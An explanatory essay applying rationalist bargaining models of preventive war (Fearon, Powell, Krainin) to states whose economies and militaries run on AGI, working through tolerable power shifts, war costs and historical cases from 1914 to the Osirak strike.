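# War between post-AGI states: how destructive it would be, and how large a power shift peace could survive

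## Why can a coming shift in power lead states to fight?

A preventive war is one that a declining state starts to halt or prevent a rival's rise. The rival's chance of winning a war is about to grow, so the declining state fights while its own odds are still tolerable. The idea goes back to Thucydides, but the mathematical theory of it dates mostly from the 1990s. That theory treats war as the result of failed bargaining. It depends only on how much a war would destroy and how far the odds of winning are about to move, whatever weapons the two sides hold. It can therefore also cover post-AGI states, whose economies, research and armed forces run largely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people.

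### The bargain that beats a war

Wars are costly and yet they recur, a puzzle that Fearon (1995) put at the centre of the subject in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Whatever settlement a war ends in, the two sides could have agreed to it without the deaths and destruction, and they know this before they start. An explanation of a war between rational governments must therefore show why they could not find a deal that both preferred to fighting, not just that one of them expected to gain by it.

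Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1, such as territory or influence over a region. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 0.1 whether it wins or not. On average, A gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, and B gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A will therefore accept any split that gives it at least 0.5, and B will accept any split that leaves it at least 0.3, so A can get at most 0.7. Both states prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

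Theorists call this interval the bargaining range. If A's chance of winning is p and the two states' costs are c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, and it exists as long as the combined costs are above zero. Its width is the peace surplus, the amount the two states together save by not fighting. In this example the surplus is 0.2, so a war would destroy a fifth of the value in dispute. The destruction share is this fraction counted over the present and the future together. Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so the same physical damage counts for more when a state has little to win.

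Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lectures, points out that this result holds wherever the existing border lies. If B holds only 0.2, it would rather fight than accept that, but A would rather give way than fight, so the border moves and there is no war. Even a state that is certain to lose keeps some bargaining power, because it can still inflict losses on its conqueror. If A were sure to win but victory were worth only 0.9 after those losses, A would do better to accept 0.95 than to fight.

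Fearon's argument so far rests on three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it exactly. Leaders must not prefer a coin toss for the whole stake to a certain half of it. And the stake must be divisible. Readers tend to doubt this last assumption, because nobody can cut a throne or a holy city in two. Fearon replies that states can pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns, and that when they refuse to, the obstacle usually lies in their domestic politics.

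### Two ways for the bargain to fail

One kind of war comes from private information. Suppose A believes that it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts A's chance at only 0.4 (invented numbers again). A then insists on a share of at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.5, so no deal satisfies both. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each government gets a better deal if the other thinks it is strong. Each therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and neither has much reason to believe the other. Offering real proof can weaken a state. In Fearon's example, Japan could hardly have shown Russia in 1904 how it planned to win without making a win less likely.

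How much secrecy threatens peace depends on what the states are hiding. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) survey the formal results in *Causes of War*. If the states hide only how much they mind the costs of fighting, a mediator can propose dividing whatever is in dispute in proportion to military strength, and both sides will accept. If they hide their military strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even when they can sign a binding treaty.

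The other kind of war comes from a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nobody can prevent that. A coming power shift creates this problem even if both governments agree on the odds of winning a war, now and later, and understand each other's motives.

### A promise that will not hold

In a ten-year version of the example, A and B divide a stake worth 1 each year and value every year equally. A war in any year settles the division for good, and each side loses value equal to a tenth of whatever is still to be divided. A would win a war in the first year with probability 0.6 and a war in any later year with probability 0.9, so the power shift is 0.3. A is the rising state and B is the declining state.

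If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 = 4, minus the 1 it loses by fighting, or 3. A can expect 5. A treaty that gave A 0.6 and B 0.4 in each of the ten years would be worth 6 to A and 4 to B, so both would do better than by fighting.

The next year, A can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of everything that remains if it fights, so it has no reason to go on accepting 0.6. B would get nothing, on average, from a war at those odds, so it gives way and can hope to keep at most 0.2 a year. Even if A foresees this and gives B the entire stake in the first year as compensation, B's total is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. B can expect 3 from fighting at once, so it attacks in the first year.

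A is sincere when it offers the ten-year treaty. Slantchev stresses that the rising state wants to bind itself, because doing so would spare it a war it would much rather avoid. But it has no way to make its later self comply. Inside a country a court would enforce the contract, but no authority can police agreements between states. Scholars of international relations call this absence "anarchy". Fearon's contribution was to specify which promises fail because of anarchy, which people often cite only vaguely as a cause of war.

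B also has a commitment problem. If B could commit now to fighting next year rather than yielding, A could not use its new strength to win concessions, and B would have no need to fight this year. But A knows that next year B will prefer yielding to fighting.

B would have kept the peace if the shift had been smaller. Had A's chance risen only to 0.8, B could have hoped for up to 0.3 in each later year and 3.7 in all. A more destructive war would also have kept B from attacking. If each side lost a fifth of what remained by fighting, instead of a tenth, B could expect only 2 from attacking now and up to 3.7 from waiting, even with the full shift to 0.9. The more a war would destroy, the larger the shift that peace can survive, though working out the exact trade-off takes some algebra.

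If B waits in the example, there is no later war. B would rather give in than fight by then, so A gets its way and B lives on terms it hates. People misunderstand this part of Fearon's argument more than any other. The declining state need not expect an attack; it "fears the peace it will have to accept". Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait, in which Washington worried that Iraq would gain leverage over oil prices, not that it would invade the United States. As Slantchev notes, it follows that a rising state cannot calm its rival by arguing that it will never attack, because the rival may believe this and still prefer to fight now.

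More openness may not help either. It should make war less likely when the cause is private information about each side's strength, but it can make war more likely when power is about to shift. On Slantchev's account, a declining state that does not know whether its decline will be mild or severe may well choose peace if it thinks a mild decline is likely enough. If an inspector proved that the decline would be severe, the state would lose that reason to keep the peace.

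Fearon notes that a rising state may have good reason to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength, to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. European governments once did something similar when they let their neighbours take compensating territory. Such concessions work only where states can reliably transfer or limit whatever makes them strong.

### Preventive and preemptive war

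A state fights a preemptive war when it strikes first because it believes that an attack on it is imminent. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish preemptive from preventive war by what the attacker fears, which is an immediate attack in the first and a long-term change in the balance of power in the second. Levy distinguishes them by whether the attacker wants a war. Preemptors do not want one but feel that they have no choice, whereas preventers want one now rather than later.

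Preemption, unlike prevention, also requires an advantage in striking first. Suppose that in the one-year example, A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first but only 0.45 if B did. A will then refuse any peaceful share below 0.65, and B any share below 0.45. These minimum shares add up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide. Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who each do best by shooting the other in the back. This is also a commitment problem, although it doesn't involve a power shift.

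He doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. In 1914 several European governments held extreme views about the value of moving first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thought preventive motives were more common and more important, but that even these probably make war likelier in combination with other causes, such as private information, more often than they cause it alone. The theory is limited because it identifies when two perfectly informed governments have no enforceable bargain, and actual governments are never perfectly informed.

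A declining state also has options short of full war. One is a preventive strike, a limited attack or act of sabotage meant to slow a rival's rise. A government that would never launch an invasion might consider such a strike.

### Where AGI comes in

No post-AGI state exists yet, and specialists do not agree on what AGI is. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each give their own definition, but most describe a system that can do a wide range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. The exact definition matters less for a theory of preventive war than how AGI would change the balance of power between states.

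It might move that balance a long way. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether a small lead in AI could compound into a large one and end in a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that any state could achieve this, but they worry that foreign governments might fear it anyway, and fear for their countries' survival.

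Promises are then very hard to believe, partly because a penalty that looks heavy today, such as a large sum of money, may look trivial to a state whose economy AI has since multiplied. Intentions also change. Officials leave, and those who stay may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach. Fearon's argument doesn't depend on such changes, so they are an additional reason for doubt. Patell and Guest think uncertainty helps somewhat, because a rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the leading state would abuse it, needs less reassurance than one that is sure of both.

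Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the claim that a rival's approaching superintelligence could open a window for a disarming preventive strike as part of the hype around military AI. But Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, and a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to leap ahead has the same motive to act as one that is right.

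States could try to deal with all this through a restraint agreement, in which they agree not to develop or use certain powers for a time. (Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean one state's decision not to threaten the survival of others.) They have no strong precedent to build on. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026).

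Suppose several post-AGI states agreed to hold back while they deliberated about the long-term future. Their relative strength would keep changing while they talked, and a state that was losing ground would have to ask whether its rival would still honour the terms in twenty years, when the rival no longer needed to. The declining state would face the same problem as B, but over a longer period and with more to lose.

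Whether a state would attack to head off a shift in power depends largely on how much it would suffer in the war, and researchers disagree about that. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The rival would keep its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues the opposite, that a lead in AI can put a rival's nuclear deterrent at risk.

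## How large a shift can peace survive?

In the ten-year example, B attacked because A's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.6 to 0.9. B would have kept the peace if that chance had been about to rise only to 0.8, so the break-even point lies between 0.8 and 0.9. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general formula for it. When both states care a great deal about the future, the formula depends only on the size of the power shift and the share of the stake that a war would destroy.

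### Fighting now or taking the best available promise

A is again the rising state and B the declining one. They divide a stake that yields 1 in every period, forever. Both have the same discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that they give the next period relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9, 1 next period is worth 0.9 today, 1 in the period after that is worth 0.81, and the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

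A would win a war today with probability p. From the next period on it would win with probability p + Δ, where Δ is the power shift. A war settles the matter for good, and it destroys a share d of the stake in every period from then on. The winner takes what survives and the loser gets nothing. (In the ten-year example each side paid a fixed cost whether it won or lost. That difference turns out to matter.)

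B wins a war today with probability 1 − p and then enjoys 1 − d in each period, so fighting now is worth

(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ).

Now for the most that A could credibly promise B in return for peace. In the present period A can give up the entire stake, which is worth 1. It can't give more, because there is nothing more to give. From the next period on, A could get (p + Δ)(1 − d) per period by fighting, so B would not believe a promise by A to live on less than that. B can hope for everything above it, and waiting is therefore worth at most

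1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)] / (1 − δ).

B attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − δ(p + Δ)(1 − d),

and collecting the terms that contain 1 − d on one side gives

δ(p + Δ) − p > d/(1 − d).

If the states are very patient, δ is close to 1 and the left side is close to Δ. The condition for war is then simply

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is B's loss from the shift, which is the drop in its chance of winning multiplied by the share of the stake that would survive a war. The right side is the peace surplus. Peace can hold as long as the surplus makes up for the loss. When it doesn't, B fights, because A would not later respect any division of the stake that is good enough for B.

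Suppose, using invented numbers, that A and B are evenly matched today and a war would destroy a fifth of the stake. B can get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 per period by fighting now. If A's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.7, A will later insist on 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, leaving B with 0.44, so B waits. If A's chance is about to rise to 0.8, A will insist on 0.64, leaving B with 0.36, so B attacks. At 0.75, B gets 0.40 either way.

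### The tolerable shift

For patient states, the largest shift that still allows a peaceful settlement (the tolerable shift) is therefore d/(1 − d). The figures below are calculated from Powell's formula. The last column applies them to two states that start with even odds.

| Share of the stake a war would destroy (d) | Tolerable shift | A's chance of winning can rise from 0.50 to |
|---|---|---|
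| 1% | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 33% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When a war would destroy only a small share of the stake, the tolerable shift is about the same as that share. If a war would destroy one per cent of the stake, for example, a change of just over one percentage point in the odds is enough to start it. As the destruction share rises, the tolerable shift grows faster than it does, because a more destructive war wastes more and also leaves less to win, so B's present chance of winning is worth less.

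The bottom row implies that if war would destroy a third of the stake, preventive war between equals is ruled out however large the shift. Each state starts with a 0.5 chance of winning, so its chance can rise by at most 0.5. Even if B expects to become completely helpless, it does no better by attacking. Attacking now would give it half of the surviving two thirds, or one third of the stake. If it waits, A will be certain to win a war but would get only two thirds of the stake from it, so B can still keep the remaining third.

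The answer changes with the rising state's starting odds. If its chance of winning starts at 0.2, it can rise by 0.8, and war would have to destroy about 44 per cent of the stake to rule out a preventive attack. If its chance starts at 0.8, 17 per cent is enough. Both figures are calculated from Powell's formula. If war would destroy at least half the stake, no shift makes B attack, whatever the starting odds.

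A third of the stake is a very large amount, because d covers the future as well as the present. If the states discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the stake is worth about 33 times its annual yield, so a third of it is worth 11 years' yield. A war that ruined one year's output, after which the economy recovered, would destroy far less than that, although what belongs in d may be different for an automated economy.

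The figure of a third also depends on which state bears the costs of war. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) describes an earlier model of his in which each state bears its own cost of fighting whether it wins or loses, as in the ten-year example. For patient states, the tolerable shift is then the sum of the two costs. This is almost the same as in the 2006 model when the costs are small. But if they add up to a third of the stake, peace survives a shift of only 0.33 instead of 0.50, and equal states are safe from any shift only if their combined costs reach half the stake. The results differ because B's bargaining power after a complete shift comes from the damage A would suffer by conquering it. In the 2006 model, a state that is certain to win bears all the destruction, so B can threaten A with all of it, whereas if each side bears its own costs, B can threaten A only with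 A's share.

### Why speed matters

States are never perfectly patient, so the version of the condition that still contains δ is the more realistic one:

δ(p + Δ) − p > d/(1 − d).

Impatience makes peace easier to keep. The more the states discount the future, the less B's future loss matters compared with what A can give up now. The left side can even be negative, in which case B would not attack even if war cost nothing. This happens when A's chance of winning grows by a smaller percentage than the states discount the future. With a discount of 3 per cent a year, a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 in a year doesn't justify an attack, because holding the entire stake for that year is worth more to B than the percentage point it loses.

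A period in the model can be any length. If it is a month, δ is very close to 1, and almost nothing A can hand over in that time makes up for a large shift. If the same shift takes a decade, A can offer ten years' worth of concessions before it becomes strong. A rapid rise is dangerous partly because it leaves A so little time to make concessions.

Powell's 2004 paper generalises this beyond war. In its model, two parties divide a continuing flow of benefits, cannot commit to future divisions, and can each secure a share by force or some other costly means. Every equilibrium is wasteful if, at some point, the amount one party could secure is about to grow by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each party has received what it could secure on its own. What the other party could take now and what the rising party could take next period then add up to more than there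 is to divide, so no peaceful arrangement can satisfy both.

The "use of force" need not be a war. One of Powell's examples is Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups, in which an elected government of the poor would like to buy off a rich elite by keeping taxes low. It can keep them low this year, but the elite can threaten a coup only during an economic crisis, and once the crisis passes the government will raise taxes again. The elite knows this and strikes during the crisis. Powell finds the same structure in models of secessionist war and of political parties that write rigid laws before losing office. In the 2006 paper he shows that the same structure applies to first-strike advantages, with the gap between attacking first and being attacked replacing Δ.

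The promise fails in all these cases partly because A can't pay now with wealth it will only have later. Powell notes in a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that anything that increases what the rising side can commit to giving makes the problem easier, and he mentions borrowing and foreign aid. If A could borrow heavily against its expected growth and pay its rival at once, peace could survive a larger shift than the table allows.

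### Can slow shifts cause war?

The condition compares the surplus with the shift in a single period, and Powell was not sure that real shifts are often large enough to meet it. He thought differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause war in this way, but added that nobody can determine realistic values for such a simple model. The handbook chapter calls the size of the required shift a reason for suspicion. States choose how much to spend on their armed forces, so a state whose economy falls behind can move money from consumption to defence and make up part of the loss.

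The best statistical evidence Powell could find comes from American state politics, not war. De Figueiredo found that parties which expect to lose control of a legislature are more likely to pass laws that constrain their successors. Power shifts abruptly in a legislature because a few seats decide who has a majority. No such rule governs power between countries, and it is less clear what could change the odds of winning a war so quickly. Powell suggests that a third party could do so by changing sides, a possibility that a model with only two countries leaves out. He ends the chapter by calling the empirical importance of shifting power an open question.

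Krainin (2015) derives a condition under which relatively slow shifts in power can cause a preventive war if they persist, which weakens the objection that real shifts are too slow to do so. His result connects the bargaining models with power transition theory, an older school that explains major wars by the long-term rise of one great power relative to another.

Adding up several periods in Powell's model shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in four yearly steps of 0.05, a war destroys 10 per cent of the stake, and the states discount the future by 3 per cent a year. The tolerable shift for patient states is 0.11. Each step is less than half of that, so B has no reason to fight if it compares only one year with the next.

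Waiting looks worse to B if it considers all four years of A's rise. The whole stake is worth 33.3, so B can expect 0.5 × 0.9 × 33.3 = 15.0 from attacking now. If B waits, the most A can offer is the entire stake during those four years, which is worth 3.8 to B. After that, A can insist on 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the stake, and B's remaining 0.37 is worth 10.9 in today's terms. Waiting therefore gives B at most 14.7, so it attacks in the first year, even though no single year's shift would have led it to attack. If the same rise had taken five years, waiting would have given B up to 15.3, and it would not have had this reason to attack.

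Speed still matters after Krainin's result, but it has to be measured over the whole rise rather than a single year. In this example, spreading the same shift over one more year changes the outcome. Neither the declining state nor its rival can assume that peace will hold just because each yearly change is small.

Krainin also finds that a shift that causes war may do so only after a delay. If the balance of power will hold steady for ten years and then move sharply against B, B loses nothing by waiting for most of that time, since it could get as much from a war in year nine as in year one. The war comes shortly before the shift. A long peace between a rising and a declining state therefore does not show that the rise is small enough to be safe.

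### Who keeps the peace surplus?

All the figures so far assume, as Powell's preventive-war model does, that B makes the offers and A can only accept them or fight. After the shift, B offers A exactly what A could get from a war and keeps everything that peace saves. This surplus helps compensate B for growing weaker, so d/(1 − d) is the largest shift that peace can survive in the best case. A lasting settlement exists for any smaller shift, but the states reach it only if enough of the surplus goes to B.

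Fearon's 1995 model gives the surplus to A. Once A has grown stronger, it raises its demands until B is only just willing to give in rather than fight. In that model each state pays a one-off cost for going to war, in place of a share of the stake. If c is B's cost, and A's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂, then attacking now is worth

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

to B. If it waits, it can again have at most the whole stake in the first period. After that it gets only as much as it could by fighting at the worse odds, so waiting is worth at most

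1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c].

B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

B's cost of war, c, does almost nothing to deter it here. B incurs c immediately if it fights, but waiting only delays the loss, because one period later A exploits the same cost by demanding so much more that B ends up no better off than if it had fought. A's own cost of fighting doesn't appear in the condition because B can't profit from it.

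Suppose A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and δ is 0.9, so that the whole stake is worth 10. The left side of both conditions is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04. Under Powell's condition, war occurs only if d/(1 − d) is below 0.04, meaning that it would destroy less than about 4 per cent of the stake. Under Fearon's, B attacks if 0.01 × c is below 0.04, meaning that the war would cost it less than 4, or 40 per cent of the stake.

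Part of this gap is a matter of definition. Powell's d is the share that the winner loses to war, and Fearon's c is what B alone loses, once. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the level of destruction below which B attacks in each combination. Powell's case is at the top left and Fearon's at the bottom right, and the other two are calculated from their models.

| Who keeps the surplus after the shift | War destroys a share of the stake | Each side pays a one-off cost |
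|---|---|---|
| B, the declining state | about 4% of the stake | about 4% of the stake, both sides' costs together |
| A, the rising state | about 29% of the stake | 40% of the stake, B's cost alone |

If A keeps the surplus instead of B, the figure rises from 4 to 29 per cent, even with Powell's own measure of destruction. The definition of the cost of war also matters when A keeps the surplus, but it hardly matters when B does. Most of the difference between the two models therefore comes from who gains from peace after the power shift.

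So if the declining state can expect to keep the savings from peace, only shifts that are large relative to the losses from war lead to war. If it can't, a shift of a tenth can make it attack even when its losses from fighting would exceed a third of the value of everything in dispute.

Powell discusses this point in an appendix on a related problem, in which states bargain over territory that is itself a source of strength, such as a mountain pass. In Fearon's model of that problem, any sudden jump in the odds, however small, can lead to war. Powell objects that patient states will treat a one-off loss from fighting as negligible when they compare it with an endless stream of benefits. The same objection applies to the 1995 formula. He then assumes instead that war destroys a share of the stake, so that the loss stays significant. With this change, a jump must reach d/(1 − d) to cause war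 if the declining state makes the offers, but a jump of any size still can if its rival makes them.

Patient states need not go to either extreme. If B expects to keep a fraction s of the peace surplus after the shift, the tolerable shift becomes

s × d/(1 − d).

If A and B share the surplus equally, every figure in the first table falls by half. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, peace can then survive a shift of 0.125 instead of 0.25. Between equals, war must destroy half of the stake, instead of a third, to rule out preventive war altogether. These results, too, are calculated from Powell's model; he does not state them.

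Neither author explains who would get the surplus in practice. Both let one side make a final offer, which is convenient for modeling but is little evidence of how governments bargain. A state that has just become much stronger seems unlikely to leave the whole gain from peace to its weaker rival, so the first table is best read as a list of upper limits. States could write a more generous division into a restraint agreement, but that promise would face the same commitment problem.

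Powell also treats shifts in power as outside the two states' control. Shifts that a state chooses, by building up its forces or holding them back, raise further problems.

### When peace is expensive

The peace surplus shrinks if states must pay for arms to keep the peace. In most of these models, armies cost nothing until states use them. Powell adds a version in which each state must spend part of its resources on arms in every period to deter the other, and a state that wins a war can stop paying. If the states are patient and attacking brings no advantage, at least one of them prefers to fight when the two together spend more on deterrence than a war would destroy, even if the balance of power never moves. This would happen, for example, if arms took 6 per cent of their combined resources in every period and a war would permanently destroy 5 per cent of those resources.

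Eisenhower considered something close to this in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He wrote that the United States would have to be able at any moment to do more damage to the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union could do in return. He thought this would deter an attack, but he worried that the cost of maintaining that ability indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some kind of dictatorship. His government might then, he wrote, have to ask whether it owed it to future generations to start the war at the most favourable moment.

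## Have high costs restrained preventive war in the past?

Neither Eisenhower nor any other American president started the preventive war with the Soviet Union that Eisenhower wrote about. The theory suggests they held back because the war might have destroyed more than the United States stood to lose by waiting. But governments pass up preventive wars for many reasons. Researchers have fairly good evidence that expected power shifts make war more likely, but much weaker evidence that high expected costs have prevented it.

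### Do expected shifts lead to war?

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, a study written for international lawyers, covers 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997. Its best estimate is that 29 per cent of them were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the method. Preventive wars alone presumably make up a smaller share. The study classes the other wars as revisionist, meaning roughly that the attacker wanted to change the existing order in its favour.

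A count of wars can't show that expected shifts in power caused them, because it leaves out every pair of states that expected a shift and stayed at peace. Including those pairs requires measuring how leaders expect their chances of winning to change, but most data record only states' current power. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast future power and used its forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war goes up, the other state becomes more likely to start a war against it.

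This supports the part of Powell's condition about the size of the shift. Testing the other part would require knowing how much leaders thought a war would destroy. That is harder to estimate, because death counts measure a war's destruction only after it has happened and don't exist for wars that leaders avoided.

*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) comes closer to a test of cost. It extends Lemke's work on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992 and looks at the interest that governments paid on their debts. The study finds that higher interest makes war more likely, even though governments borrow to fight and expensive credit should discourage war by raising its cost. Powell's point about borrowing suggests a reason, since high interest rates also make it more expensive for a rising state to compensate its rival in advance. If this is what happened, raising the cost of war does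 little for peace when it also raises the cost of a settlement. The study's other main result is that improbable but extreme shifts are the most dangerous. Powell's formula treats the shift as certain, so it can't distinguish a small chance of a collapse in power from a sure but modest decline.

Many statistical studies measure power with an index from the Correlates of War project, which combines the size of the armed forces, military spending, total and urban population, iron and steel production, and energy use. Levy, in *Preventive War*, objects that such figures capture gradual growth but miss sudden jumps. In 1904 Japan feared what Russia could do in East Asia once the trans-Siberian railway was complete, and in 1955 a Czech arms sale to Egypt alarmed Israel. The index doesn't properly capture either change. It would register large and rapid economic shifts, but Monteiro and Debs (2018),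 in *An Economic Theory of War*, call these "exceedingly rare". The index may therefore work worst for the kind of shift most likely to start a war.

### Five decisions

Unlike the statistics, individual decisions could in principle show whether leaders held back because of the cost of war. Levy's early article *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* treats the preventive motive as depending partly on a state's chance of winning now at an acceptable cost. The five cases below differ in the power shift the declining state feared and in the kind of war it risked.

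| Case | Feared shift | Military risk of acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | By 1917, Germany might lose a two-front war | A general war that many expected to be short | War |
| United States and Soviet Union, late 1940s and early 1950s | A large Soviet nuclear arsenal | Full-scale war | No attack |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | A first Chinese nuclear weapon | Retaliation for a limited strike, and perhaps a larger war | No attack |
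| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | An Iraqi nuclear weapon | Retaliation by a state already at war with Iran | Strike on the Osirak reactor |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | A Syrian nuclear weapon | Retaliation for a limited strike | Strike on the suspected nuclear site |

German military leaders in 1914 were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought alone. According to Levy, they feared the alliance of Russia and France. By 1917 Russia would have finished reforming its army and modernising its railways, and Germany might then no longer be able to win on two fronts. *Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) reports the conventional view that the first participants expected a quick and decisive war. The theory predicts an attack when the shift in power is large and the expected costs of war are low. But if the conventional view is right, 1914 can't show whether high costs restrain leaders,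 because those who chose war did not foresee them.

German leaders in 1914 did care about political costs. They wanted the war but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Levy gives this as an example of how governments with a preventive motive sometimes try to provoke a war so that the other side takes the blame.

By contrast, the United States chose not to attack the Soviet Union to prevent its first nuclear test in 1949, or China to prevent its first in 1964. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Levy quotes, attributed American reluctance to public opinion. He thought Americans would support really bold action only if they were very angry or frightened, and that a sudden rise in an enemy's capability would not frighten them enough. Brodie also thought that politicians seldom gamble everything now for a speculative gain far in the future. Levy adds that elected leaders must answer for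 a war they start but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. In Powell's terms, such leaders have a low discount factor, which makes peace easier to keep even if war would do little damage.

Levy does not say how much the expected destruction influenced either American decision. The cost that troubled Eisenhower in his 1953 letter was that of an endless armed peace, which was a reason to fight.

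The two Israeli cases were preventive strikes, which governments weigh differently from preventive wars. Levy argues that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack when it carries the rival across an important threshold, and his clearest example is the nuclear threshold. A government considering a strike must ask how likely and how damaging a military response would be, whether the strike would work, and how soon the target could rebuild. If the target could rebuild within a few years, the gain may not justify the risk. When Israel struck Iraq in 1981, Iraq had been at war with Iran since 1980 and was poorly placed to begin another war against Israel. That may have made the strike look less risky, although Levy does not make this argument.

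The most useful comparison is between China in 1964, which the United States did not attack, and Iraq in 1981, which Israel bombed. Both countries were about to acquire nuclear weapons, and an attacker could have tried to stop either with a limited strike. If the United States held back because it expected more retaliation than Israel did, the comparison supports the theory that high costs restrain preventive war. But Israel may instead have attacked because it felt more threatened, as a small country close to its enemy.

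### Fear of the rival, or fear of the cost?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tried to separate the two explanations statistically. They collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. Instead, states were more likely to attack when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and they would then accept substantial costs.

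The study used earlier violent conflict between the two states as one indicator of threat. Its estimated coefficient is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. A later team reproduced this figure from the original data and code. The coefficient isn't a change in probability, so one can't tell from it alone how much more often former enemies attack.

These results count less strongly against the idea that high costs keep the peace than they seem to, partly because a state that fears for its survival has more at stake. The same retaliation is then smaller relative to what the state is fighting for, so it may accept heavy losses and still act as Powell's condition predicts. The data also include attacks made in the middle of wars, when the attacker was already suffering most of the losses that fighting brings.

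There are also few cases to learn from. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The dataset he built with Kreps stops in 2000, so it omits the Syrian strike and the strikes on Iran that began in 2025. The most informative cases would be those in which a government considered an attack and then decided against it, because only these could show why it changed its mind.

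Governments have decided against preventive war for reasons other than the destruction they expected. Critics often say that Britain and France should have fought Germany in 1936, when it moved troops into the Rhineland, instead of waiting three years while it rearmed. Silverstone, whose work Levy discusses, argues that British leaders feared that even a successful war would divide opinion at home and leave Europe with an unstable order that few would accept as legitimate. Levy thinks this argument needs more testing. He also holds that Britain appeased Germany in the 1930s largely because it expected the shift in Germany's favour to be temporary. If the destruction share included the harm of a peace that few accepted as legitimate, it would no longer measure physical or economic damage, and almost any decision not to fight would seem to confirm the theory.

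Some restraint does not appear in the historical record, because a state that expects its rivals to see and attack a weapons programme may never start one, as Debs and Monteiro argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*.

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the hardest case for the view that high costs prevent war. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". Weak states rarely attack stronger rivals whose lead is growing, but Japan did. Its leaders saw that they couldn't keep up with American economic power, and trade restrictions threatened to cut them off from vital resources. Powell's formula doesn't easily explain this decision, because a state that is already likely to lose has so little left to protect that even a moderately destructive war should deter it. Levy points to psychological research that may help explain the gamble. People facing losses tend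 to take risks they would otherwise refuse, and leaders tend to take excessive risks to keep what they have.

Levy knows of no war that the preventive motive was sufficient to cause. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 after Czechoslovakia sold Egypt arms, but the attack also depended on other conditions, including Israeli leaders' belief that another war was coming anyway. This makes the role of cost even harder to isolate. If a coming power shift causes war only in combination with another condition, such as an old rivalry or a lack of allies, peace may have held because that condition was absent, whatever a war would have cost.

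### Why preventive wars are so destructive

Weisiger argues that the cost of war, treated so far as a given, depends partly on why leaders fight. Most interstate wars are limited, with a median length of about four months. The tenth of wars that were both long and intense account for 86 per cent of battle deaths over the past two centuries, and he traces the worst of them to commitment problems.

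In his account, a war that began because the two sides disagreed about their strength tends to end once the fighting has shown which of them was wrong. But fighting doesn't reduce a declining state's fear of the future. Unless it is defeated militarily, it will usually fight on until it has stopped its rival's rise or the rise has already happened. Stopping the rise normally takes an unusually large victory, so the declining state's aims are also more ambitious than usual.

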